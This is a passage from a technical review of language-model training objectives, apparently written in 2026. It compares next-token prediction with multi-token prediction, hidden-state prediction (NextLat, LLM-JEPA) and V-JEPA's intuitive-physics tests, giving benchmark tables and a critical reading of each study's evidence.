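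Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second identifies the node that leads to it. They also find the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

They also trained small models on two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. In 3-SAT, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven.

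### From code benchmarks to frontier models

On ordinary data, the gains are smaller and less consistent. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on code, removing a layer from the shared trunk for each head they added to keep the models the same size. Multi-token prediction made the smallest models worse, but it helped the largest solve 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MBPP score by 3.8 points after 200 billion tokens of training. After a trillion tokens, the gain on MBPP was 2.4 points, and there was no gain on HumanEval when the model had one attempt per problem.

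Results on natural language were weaker. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, predicting two tokens ahead made no difference, and predicting four made the model slightly worse. On grade-school maths, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens but behind after 500 billion. Multi-token models wrote better summaries, though their lead shrank with more training.

The extra heads also speed up generation through speculative decoding. They draft the next few tokens, and the main model checks the draft in a single pass, keeping the tokens before the first one it rejects. With exact checking, this doesn't change the quality of the output. Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token model generated code three times as fast with this method.

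Many leading open-weight models now use multi-token prediction. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them. Developers usually give both quality and speed as reasons. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports an ablation in which multi-token prediction improved results across benchmarks, especially in reasoning.

Many of the refinements, however, are for speed. MiniMax used one extra prediction module for most of pretraining and three near the end so the model could draft more tokens. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three prediction layers that share parameters, which saves memory and makes drafts more accurate. In the paper's tests, GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar design, meant to keep longer drafts accurate.

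A developer who only wants speed doesn't need to pretrain with multi-token prediction. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tests a version of Qwen3-4B that learned to draft several tokens through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Checking drafted tokens less strictly can also make drafting faster, but wrong tokens may then enter the text and cause errors in later predictions. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make the prediction heads more robust by also training them with parts of the context hidden. This method had the best average score on four of the five models they tested, beating ordinary multi-token training by up to 2.5 points.

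In all these models, multi-token prediction is an auxiliary objective, so their success doesn't show that a model could do without next-token prediction. MiniMax, for example, kept the next-token loss and gave the extra loss a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1. Bachmann and Nagarajan came closer to testing a replacement when they used "teacherless" training, in which a model must predict the whole answer without seeing any of it. Models trained this way solved some of the easier path-star graphs, but on most graphs they could not even fit the training data.

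### Useful signal and noise in the extra loss

Teoh's analysis helps explain why the gains on ordinary text are so small. Suppose a head must predict "broke" from "She dropped the glass" and gives it a probability of 0.2. Two words later, the ordinary next-token head predicts the same word after seeing "and it", and gives it 0.6. The training target for the correct word is 1. The extra head's error then splits into two parts:

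$$0.2-1=(0.2-0.6)+(0.6-1).$$

In general, if $p$ is the extra head's prediction, $q$ is the model's own next-token prediction for the same position, and $x$ is the true token, then $p-x=(p-q)+(q-x)$, and the gradient splits the same way. The $p-q$ part pulls the extra head towards the model's later, better-informed prediction. The $q-x$ part, which Teoh calls the residual, contains the next-token head's remaining error and a lot of random noise. For example, if the next-token head gives "broke" a probability of 60% and it does come next 60% of the time, $q-x$ is −0.4 in those cases and +0.6 in the rest, which averages out to zero.

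Teoh trained models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters on about 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The residual made up about 80% of the extra gradient that reached the shared trunk. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times lower than that of the useful part in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. A small step along the useful part of the gradient lowered the next-token loss, while a step along the residual raised it.

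Soft-MTP, Teoh's modified method, removes the residual from the updates to the trunk and the extra heads. The table shows perplexity on held-out web text and average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Parameters | Measure | Next-token only | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | Perplexity | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 47.4 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| 332 million | Perplexity | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 |
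| | Accuracy (%) | 50.8 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| 689 million | Perplexity | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 54.8 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 1.2 billion | Perplexity | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 |

Next-token training alone gave the lowest perplexity at every size. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which proposes predicting hidden states, also reports that multi-token objectives made next-token prediction worse. But Teoh's largest multi-token models did better than the next-token model at some tasks after further training on maths and code. Given 64 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the next-token model solved 39.0%, the standard multi-token model 40.9% and the Soft-MTP model 43.9%. On GSM8K, the scores were 47.7%, 48.6% and 49.7%, in the same order.

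The comparison is not entirely even. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but at 1.2 billion parameters multi-token training used 26% more computation per token, which could have gone toward more next-token training. On the other hand, Teoh gave the extra loss a weight of 1.0, much higher than MiniMax's, and lower weights did less harm to next-token prediction.

The useful part of the extra gradient comes from the model's own next-token predictions, so the two objectives are closely linked here. The split may also explain why multi-token training helps so much more on path-star than on ordinary text. Once a path-star model has learned to look up edges, its next-token predictions for the later nodes are almost perfect, and the residual nearly vanishes. The residual doesn't vanish in ordinary text, which always contains words that nobody could predict with certainty.

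### Shortcuts that break the rules

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also make it worse at distinguishing possible steps from impossible ones. Zhong, Liao and colleagues show this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), using a tiny linear model trained on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. The model learned only the steps in the data when it was trained to predict one step ahead, but training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs. C and D both lead to E, so learning to predict E from one of them also affected the other.

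Transformers trained to find routes through 100-node graphs showed a weaker version of the same effect. The test cases were chosen so that a legal move and an illegal one led towards the same later move.

| Training | Random graph, probability on legal moves | Street map, probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Two tokens ahead | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Four tokens ahead | 0.985 | 0.989 |

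The probability the network assigned to illegal moves therefore rose from 0.5% to 1.5% on the random graph and from 0.2% to 1.1% on the street map. These increases are small per move, but a single illegal move makes a route invalid. They may not matter much in practice, since multi-token training did not reduce the share of valid routes in a larger test on Manhattan taxi journeys. It also made the network's representations of different routes to the same place more similar, which should help it plan.

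### Diffusion models on puzzles

A masked diffusion model can't rely on always seeing the previous step, because training often hides it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared diffusion and next-token models on several puzzles. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems that the 85-million-parameter models solved.

| Numbers given | Next-token | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
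| Three | 95.9 | 99.5 |
| Four | 45.8 | 91.5 |
| Five | 5.1 | 46.6 |

The next-token models' mistakes suggest that they planned badly. When asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, one model wrote "51−40=11, 16\*4=64, 11+64=87". The first two equations are correct but leave no way to reach 87, so the model finished with a false equation. On problems with four numbers, the arithmetic was wrong in 0.2% of first equations and 48.9% of last ones.

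On a path-finding task with one distracting branch, next-token models failed whenever they had to look more than about one step ahead. Increasing their size from 6 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not solve the problem, but fine-tuning LLaMA 7B did. Enough scale and pretraining can therefore overcome at least some of these failures without a new objective.

On Countdown, the diffusion model's advantage seems to come more from what it learned in training than from its freedom to fill in tokens in any order. With four numbers, it solved 75% of problems even when it filled in the whole answer at once, so order could not have helped. It solved 85.6% when it filled in tokens in random order over many steps, and 91.5% when it started with the ones it was most confident about. Choosing a good order instead of a random one accounts for only about an eighth of its lead over the next-token model.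 Bidirectional attention may account for some of the rest.

Order matters much more in Sudoku, where filling in an easy cell can make others easy too. Ye and colleagues' diffusion model solved every test puzzle with six million parameters, while a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. But Kim and colleagues' next-token model solved most puzzles once its training data presented the cells in a solvable order. Much of the gap in Sudoku therefore probably comes from making next-token models fill the grid row by row.

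Being able to correct mistakes also helps. *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tested several ways of generating Sudoku solutions with the same trained models. One of them, re-corruption, adds noise back to part of the grid so that the model can change its earlier answers.

| Generation method | Masked diffusion (%) | Uniform-state diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| With re-corruption | 80.8 | 94.8 |
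| With re-corruption and confidence-based order | 88.2 | 95.5 |

For uniform-state diffusion, correcting mistakes accounted for nearly all the improvement. For masked diffusion, correcting mistakes and order both made a substantial difference. Re-corruption also raised masked diffusion's score on Boxoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 76.4% to 90.6%.

Large diffusion models make less use of this freedom when they write ordinary answers. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, recorded the order in which LLaDA2.0-flash settled on its tokens. In maths, reasoning and code, the rank correlation between that order and reading order was above 0.8 within blocks, so the model completed at least 90% of token pairs from left to right, ignoring ties. On Sudoku, it tended to fill in the easier blanks first. LLaDA2.0-flash began as a next-token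 model, which may explain why it mostly followed reading order, but left to right may also be a good order for writing out a solution.

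## Predicting hidden states instead of tokens in text models

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict tokens further ahead. Another way to make a model anticipate later text is to train it to predict its own hidden state at the next position, which is closer to what LeCun wants from a world model. Researchers have tried this on text by adding a hidden-state loss to next-token prediction, and by adapting joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) from images.

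### What next-token training leaves out of a hidden state

The hidden state at a position is the vector from the network's last layer. It is a belief state if it holds everything in the past that helps to predict the future:

$$P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_n\mid h_t)=P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Next-token training does not guarantee that a hidden state contains information about the rest of the text. Suppose a language has only two texts, "red then red" and "blue then blue". The word after the first colour is always "then", so the top-layer hidden state at the first word can be the same for both colours without raising the loss. Predicting the last word does require the colour, but a transformer can use attention to get it from a lower layer at the first word, where the two colours still have different vectors. The model can therefore predict every word after the first perfectly, even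 though the top-layer state at the first word doesn't show how the text will end. A recurrent network, which passes only a fixed-size state from one word to the next, would have to keep the colour in that state.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, by Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, proposes an added loss called NextLat to close this gap. A small second network, $g_\psi$, predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the actual next token, $\hat h_{t+1}=g_\psi(h_t,x_{t+1})$. The full loss at each position is

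$$-\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)+\lambda_h\,\mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_{t+1},\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+1}]\big)+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

The second term pulls the predicted state towards the real one, and the third makes the two states give similar token probabilities. In the example, the states after "red then" and "blue then" must differ because they predict different words. The new token is "then" in both cases, so $g_\psi$ can only get the difference from the first hidden state, which now has to include the colour. After training, developers can discard $g_\psi$ and use the transformer as usual.

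The theorem behind NextLat is that if the next-token predictions and the hidden-state predictions are both exact, every hidden state is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. Just before the last token, the hidden state gives the correct probabilities for that token, which is all the future there is. Now suppose that the hidden state at position $t+1$ is a belief state. From $h_t$, the output layer gives the probabilities of the next token, and for each possible token $g_\psi$ gives the next hidden state, which determines the probabilities of everything after it:

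$$h_t\;\rightarrow\;x_{t+1}\;\rightarrow\;h_{t+1}\;\rightarrow\;x_{t+2}\;\rightarrow\;\cdots$$

So $h_t$ is also a belief state. The proof only requires predicting the next hidden state, whereas predicting extra tokens is not enough in general, whatever fixed number is used.

The theorem applies only to a perfectly trained model. It also doesn't guarantee a compact summary, because a vector that encoded the whole past would also satisfy the definition. Any compression has to come from the limited size of the vector and the simplicity of $g_\psi$.

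### Belief states in ordinary next-token models

Next-token prediction can produce belief states even without a guarantee that it will. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers by ordinary next-token prediction on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities with every token. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map could recover the ideal observer's probabilities from the transformer's internal vectors, even when the set of possible probabilities formed a fractal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that large language models develop the same kind of geometry from a sequence in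 the prompt.

The two results are compatible. For hidden Markov models, the next-token probabilities are a fixed linear function of the belief state. If different belief states always give different next-token probabilities, a good predictor has to distinguish them in its final vector. The exceptions are cases like "red" and "blue", where two belief states give the same next-token probabilities. In a process with such cases, Shai and colleagues found the belief state spread over several layers instead of in the last one. The network still had the information, as it must in the colour example, where attention finds the colour in a lower layer. NextLat therefore mostly changes where a model keeps information about the past and how it updates that information. Only experiments can show whether this improves the model's performance.

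### The Manhattan test

Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, a task in which the true world model is a street map. The models almost always chose a legal next turn, but the maps the researchers reconstructed from the models' behaviour had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues repeated the test with 88-million-parameter models and 91 million random routes. The multi-token and NextLat models both predicted eight steps further ahead than a next-token model does.

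| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | NextLat | True map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places (%) | 97.0 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Same continuation after two routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Effective rank of hidden states | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 | – |
| Valid routes with forced detours (%) | 85 | 95 | 95 | 100 |

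The third row measures compression. If two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, a model that tracks only its position should continue both in the same way. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the hidden states use, so a lower number also means more compression. In the detour test, a random legal turn replaced the model's choice 75% of the time.

NextLat scores best or ties for best on every measure. But multi-token prediction produced the same improvement on detours and nearly the same reduction in rank, so neither effect requires hidden-state targets. NextLat's clearest advantage over multi-token prediction is on identical continuations, where predicting extra tokens did not help. The differences in valid routes are small enough that another training run might change them.

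Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test on shortest routes instead of random ones, with much rarer detours. They compared next-token prediction, eight-token prediction, and eight-token prediction with added losses that pull each prediction towards the later hidden state and the embedding of the target token. The share of valid routes after detours was 69.2% with next-token prediction, 71.6% with eight-token prediction and 73.3% with the added losses (reported standard deviations were about 1.5 points). A linear probe on the next-token model's hidden state identified the current intersection 92.6% of the time, so that model already encoded most of the information about position. The probe's accuracy was 96.4% with eight-token prediction and 96.7% with the added losses.

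Compression also had a drawback in this test. For pairs of situations that differed in position or destination, precision is how often a continuation that the model accepted in only one of them was correct according to the map. It fell from 0.357 for next-token prediction to 0.293 for eight-token prediction and 0.285 with the added losses. This looks like the same side effect that made illegal moves more likely on the 100-node graphs.

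### Puzzles and stories

NextLat did much better on the Countdown number puzzle than next-token prediction, which solved 33.1% of problems with four numbers. The table gives results, averaged over three training runs, for models that also predicted one, four or eight further steps.

| Extra steps | Multi-token (%) | NextLat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

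NextLat leads the multi-token model by nearly 16 points with one extra step, but by only 1.4 points with eight. A multi-token model can therefore learn almost as much on this task if it predicts enough tokens, while NextLat gets most of the benefit from a single step.

The difference is larger on the path-star task, where next-token prediction fails because the model can look up each edge instead of planning. NextLat solved close to 100% of graphs, whether they had two arms of nine nodes, five arms of four nodes or seven arms of six nodes. None of the token-based methods succeeded on all three kinds. The Belief State Transformer, a token-based method that also trains a second transformer to read the text backwards, solved the first two but began to fail on the third.

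This seems to be partly because the methods need different amounts of data. The models trained on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, with node numbers up to 100. Token-based methods had done better in earlier studies that generated fresh graphs for every batch and used only 50 node numbers. Huang and colleagues' successful multi-token models also had more training examples.

Another experiment tested whether hidden states contain information about words far ahead in the text. The researchers trained models on 2.7 million simple children's stories, froze the models, and trained linear probes on their hidden states to predict words up to 20 tokens ahead. Probes on NextLat predicted distant words best, while probes on multi-token models got worse quickly with distance. NextLat also predicted the next word as well as ordinary next-token training did, which multi-token training did not. The next-token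 model may have had some of the same information about distant words in a form that a linear probe could not read.

The most surprising result is that $g_\psi$, the small network that developers normally throw away, handled longer sequences than the transformer did. In the task, each token is a reordering of five items, and the model must keep track of the arrangement. A two-layer transformer trained with NextLat on sequences of 12 tokens could not handle sequences of 36. But $g_\psi$, running alone after the transformer had supplied the first hidden state, was more than 95% accurate at that length, with less than half as many parameters. Its training included no token loss on the predicted states, so it learned its update rule by predicting hidden states.

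### Results on ordinary text

The gains are much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table includes results on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Training | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Average accuracy (%) |
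|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 10.52 | 20.26 | 58.82 |
| Multi-token, two extra steps | 11.00 | 18.34 | 58.69 |
| NextLat, one step | 10.83 | 19.77 | 58.79 |
| NextLat, two steps | 10.88 | 17.83 | 59.21 |

The two-step version gained 0.39 points of accuracy over next-token prediction. It was better on five benchmarks and worse on three, which is weak evidence of a general improvement. The one-step version, which is all that the theorem requires, gained nothing. Both versions had slightly worse perplexity on web text, though they lost less than multi-token prediction. NextLat has a clearer advantage in speed, because $g_\psi$ can draft any number of tokens, even after training on only one or two steps. With the best draft length, it made generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

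Predicting hidden states may help more with code than with multiple-choice questions. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured how often a single attempt solved a HumanEval programming problem. The success rate was 8.77% with next-token prediction, 9.21% with multi-token prediction, 10.58% with NextLat and 11.33% with the paper's own method, HiLP. HiLP combines several recent hidden states into a summary and also trains the model to predict that summary several positions ahead. The paper shares several authors with the NextLat paper, and these models are far too weak at programming to show whether the advantage would hold in a strong one.

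### JEPA with paired texts

LLM-JEPA, by Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, also adds a loss to next-token prediction. It treats two texts with the same content as two views of one thing, much as two photographs can show the same object. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\lambda\,d\big(g_\phi(f_\theta(\text{text})),\,f_\theta(\text{code})\big),$$

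where $d$ is the cosine distance between the predicted and actual representations. The text might be "lines that contain a number" and the code a regular expression, which is a pattern for finding such lines. Most raw text doesn't come in matching pairs, so this is a method for fine-tuning on suitable datasets and could not replace next-token prediction in general pretraining.

The gains can be large when the data comes in pairs. On a dataset of regular expressions, accuracy rose from 57.29% with next-token loss alone to 70.42% with both losses. Pu and colleagues found a similar gain in their own runs with equal computation. LLM-JEPA scored 68.75%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored about 56%, as estimated from its error counts.

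However, results on this dataset also depend heavily on how the training is run. LLM-JEPA kept making mistakes after its alignment loss had converged, even on examples where the two representations were almost perfectly aligned. Pu and colleagues raised accuracy to 83.65% by storing past examples and applying both losses to them again. Applying the extra losses to the current batch instead gave about 81%, so most of the improvement came from repeating the losses and little from the stored examples.

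DLLM-JEPA, a version for diffusion models, needs no pairs because it makes its two views by masking the same text in two different ways. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) reports that it raised LLaDA's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 42.6% to 61.3% with four examples in the prompt. Without examples, accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 44.9%. Both baselines are far below the score LLaDA's developers reported, so they may have been unusually weak.

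### The average of two completions

All these methods keep a token loss. Dinh and Vo ask why JEPA alone has not become a standard way to train text encoders, as it has for images. They answer that masked text often has several good completions, and a model trained with squared error has to predict their average.

Take "She dropped the glass and it □", and suppose the missing word is "broke" with probability 0.6 and "bounced" with probability 0.4. Let the target encoder represent the two completions as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best single prediction is

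$$0.6\,(1,0)+0.4\,(0,1)=(0.6,\,0.4),$$

which represents neither word. Its expected squared error is 0.48. Predicting "broke" outright would give 0.8. No predictor can do better than 0.48 while the two vectors stay where they are, but the loss falls to 0.12 if the encoder halves the distance between them, and to zero if it makes them identical. A token loss has no such escape. Its minimum here is 0.67 nats, however the network arranges its vectors.

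The calculation shows that collapse would lower the loss, but training won't necessarily lead to collapse, because the stop-gradient and the slowly updated target encoder make it less likely.

An average can also be informative. In this example, (0.6, 0.4) gives the two probabilities exactly because each word has its own dimension. The average loses information when there are more possible completions than dimensions. If a third word, "survived", had the vector (0.6, 0.4), the same prediction could mean either that "survived" was certain or that the other two words had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A typical encoder has around a thousand dimensions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so some ambiguity is unavoidable in principle, but how much it matters depends on how the encoder arranges its vectors.

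NextLat mostly avoids the problem because $g_\psi$ receives the actual next token. Given "broke", it predicts the state that follows "broke" without averaging in the state that would follow "bounced". The token has the same role as an action in LeCun's world models. The losses that Zhong and colleagues added lack this protection because their model must predict later hidden states without seeing the tokens in between.

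### Collapse experiments and a counterexample

To test the argument, Dinh and Vo trained a JEPA on 100,000 English sentences and another on 100,000 images, with similar settings. The image model trained stably. The text model became unstable less than halfway through training, and by the end it gave nearly the same vector to every sentence. The effective rank of its vectors on held-out text fell to 1.57.

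They then trained several text encoders on three million sentences, froze them, and tested them on other tasks. The table shows accuracy on film reviews (positive or negative) and on SNLI, which has the same three-way task as MNLI.

| Training | Film reviews (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| JEPA | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| BYOL, masked text | 50.2 | 34.3 |
| BYOL, replaced words | 61.8 | 44.0 |
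| Barlow Twins, masked text | 64.3 | 45.6 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 |

BYOL also predicts the output of a slowly updated encoder. It collapsed when the two versions of a sentence were masked differently, but learned something when one version was intact and the other had some words replaced. Barlow Twins, which penalises redundancy between dimensions, learned something even from masked text. Masked language modelling performed far better than all of them.

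The collapse is real, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. Dinh and Vo say that ambiguity precedes collapse. Their main run fits that order, but in five reruns the text representations were already close to collapse in the early epochs. The image model used as the healthy comparison had an effective rank of only about 4.8 out of a possible 1,280, and the text model's was 4.66 before it became unstable.

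Dinh and Vo also measured ambiguity differently in text and images. For text, they filled the gap with different plausible words, but for images they added noise to the same picture, which could hardly produce a different completion. Their finding that images are less ambiguous therefore results partly from the method.

They also cite LLM-JEPA's 0.00% accuracy on regular expressions when trained without a token loss. This is poor evidence for their explanation, because the test requires the model to write code and the remaining loss doesn't reward writing. The model would probably have failed even if its representations were excellent.

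Ambiguity in text doesn't make collapse inevitable. The strongest evidence is data2vec, which Baevski and colleagues introduced in 2022, before any of these experiments. They applied it to speech, images and text, using a loss much like a JEPA's and no token loss. Its best predictions are also roughly averages over the possible completions, yet it was competitive with masked language modelling on standard language-understanding tasks.

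Two features of data2vec may explain the difference. Its targets average several layers of the network, so they describe a word in its context, and much of that context is the same whichever word fills the gap. It also normalises the targets, which makes it harder for the network to collapse to a constant output. The conditional-mean argument is best read as explaining why JEPA is fragile on text. But data2vec is an encoder, so it shows only that predicting representations can teach a network to analyse text, not that it can teach one to generate it.

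### Latent space or extra supervision?

NextLat changes the kind of target a model predicts, but it also gives the model more to learn from at each position. The best evidence that the kind of target matters is a Countdown experiment that used one-step prediction and separated the two losses.

| Training | Countdown (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token only | 33.1 |
| Adding the token-probability loss | 38.2 |
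| Adding the hidden-state loss | 50.7 |
| Adding both | 54.8 |

Requiring the predicted state to give the right token probabilities helped about as much as predicting one extra token, while requiring it to match the real hidden state helped more than three times as much.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of predicting in latent space. Each hidden state is itself trained to help predict the next one, so a one-step target can carry information about much later tokens. That would explain why multi-token prediction did nearly as well when it predicted eight steps ahead.

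Unlike the token losses, the hidden-state loss also covered the prompt, which in Countdown contains the given numbers and the target. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which adopts the one-step version of NextLat, describes this wider coverage as a way to shape hidden states while the model is still reading the context. In Countdown, however, it also means that the hidden-state loss trained the model on more positions than the token losses did. Pretraining on web text has no prompt to leave out, and there the one-step version did not improve accuracy.

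Soft-MTP doesn't use hidden-state targets, but it performs about as well on ordinary text as NextLat, which does. Teoh's largest Soft-MTP model gained about half a point of average accuracy over next-token prediction, as did a version that computed the self-distillation loss directly. The two-step NextLat model gained 0.39 points. The data, architecture and benchmarks differed somewhat, so these figures don't show which method is better, but they also give no evidence that hidden-state targets have an additional benefit.

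Most of the gains therefore probably come from extra supervision about the future, and hidden states are an efficient way to provide it when examples are scarce or the model predicts only a step or two ahead. The update rule that $g_\psi$ learned for longer sequences is the best reason to think that latent prediction can also teach something different. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare NextLat with a multi-token model that learns from the same positions, looks equally far ahead and uses the same compute.

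## World-model tests of representation prediction in video

On text, representation prediction has mostly served as a supplement to a token loss. LeCun's main case for it concerns video, where researchers have also tested it much more. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

- Much of the detail in a video is practically impossible to predict, such as the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind or the ripples on a pond.
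- A model that has to predict every pixel spends capacity on this detail anyway.
- A model that predicts representations can ignore it, because its encoder can leave it out.
- What remains is what a machine needs to understand a scene and plan.

Video does contain unpredictable detail, but how much that detail hurts a model depends on the loss. Under squared error, the best prediction for a patch of moving leaves is a blur, the average of all their possible positions. A generator that learns a probability distribution can instead produce one sharp, plausible arrangement. It still has to learn what leaves look like, which may be useless for planning, but it doesn't have to predict how each one moves.

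A further assumption is that the predictable part of a scene is also the useful part. A blank wall is perfectly predictable but usually irrelevant, and a pedestrian who might step into the road is relevant but harder to predict. LeCun acknowledges that the network's architecture implicitly determines what the representation includes, and suggests adding outputs that predict variables known to matter for a task.

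### When predicting representations should work better

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives exact solutions for linear networks trained by reconstruction and by joint embedding. A reconstruction network has to restore the original input from a small representation of a corrupted copy. A joint-embedding network has to give two corrupted copies of the input the same representation, under a constraint that rules out collapse.

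Suppose a feature has variance $v$ in the data and the corruption adds noise with variance $a$ to it. In the simplest case, where the features are independent, the joint-embedding network keeps the features with the highest $v/(v+a)$, the share of the variance that isn't noise. The reconstruction network keeps those with the highest $v^2/(v+a)$, which is that share multiplied by the feature's variance. The table uses invented numbers.

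| Feature | $v$ | $a$ | Joint-embedding score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Irrelevant but large | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Irrelevant and small | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

If a network has room for only one feature, joint embedding learns the useful feature instead of a large irrelevant one, while reconstruction learns the irrelevant one. If the irrelevant feature is small and the corruption barely affects it, the reverse happens. More training data would not correct either mistake.

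In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) found a related bias in deep linear networks. Even when both objectives lead to similar representations, JEPAs favour features with high regression coefficients, and $v/(v+a)$ is one such coefficient.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested the idea on real image networks. As they corrupted the images more severely, the accuracy of MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches, fell by 25.1% on average. The accuracy of two joint-embedding networks, DINO and BYOL, fell by 10.5% and 12.4%. This agrees with the theory, but the networks also differed in other ways. For example, BYOL had a different architecture.

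### Tests of intuitive physics

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and measuring which they look at longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. In one kind of test, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears.

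V-JEPA learns by predicting the representations of hidden blocks of video. In the test, it receives a few frames and predicts the representations of the frames that follow. Surprise is measured as the distance between the predicted and actual representations. Each pair of videos has one possible and one impossible video, and the one with the higher average surprise is classified as impossible, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

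V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks.

V-JEPA's performance varied by concept. Across five training runs, a smaller version did well on object permanence in IntPhys (85.7%) and on recognising in GRASP that unsupported objects fall (98.1%). But on GRASP it was not clearly better than an untrained network at detecting colour changes, objects passing through each other or collisions with no effect. The differences in surprise were also small. On object permanence, average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, so the test relies on comparing videos that are otherwise nearly identical.

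Garrido and colleagues then varied V-JEPA's training:

- Hiding random patches instead of large blocks cost only about five points on IntPhys, compared with 20 on ordinary video classification.
- Also hiding the end of each video, which makes training more like the test, seemed to make results slightly worse.
- A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%.
- A model trained on only 128 hours of distinct video stayed above 70% on every property.
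- Training only on a dataset of short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, left the model close to chance.

They conclude that the key is predicting in an abstract representation space, but all the models in these experiments did that. To test this, they would have had to keep V-JEPA's data and architecture and change only the target, from representations to pixels.

The comparison with VideoMAEv2 doesn't fill this gap because, as Garrido and colleagues point out, the two models had different training data. The models' surprise scores also measure different things. VideoMAEv2's score is an error in pixels, and a missing ball may add little to an error that mostly reflects texture. By LeCun's argument, this is what is wrong with predicting pixels. But VideoMAEv2's hidden layers might track the ball even if its pixel error doesn't show it.

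The language models took a different test, in which they had to state in words which video was impossible. Gemini gave no choice in 10–15% of cases, and these counted as errors. The language models had learned mainly from text and had never been trained to predict video, so their scores are weak evidence of what next-token prediction could teach a model about video.

### Harder physics tests

In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made the test harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The table includes their results on the original IntPhys for comparison.

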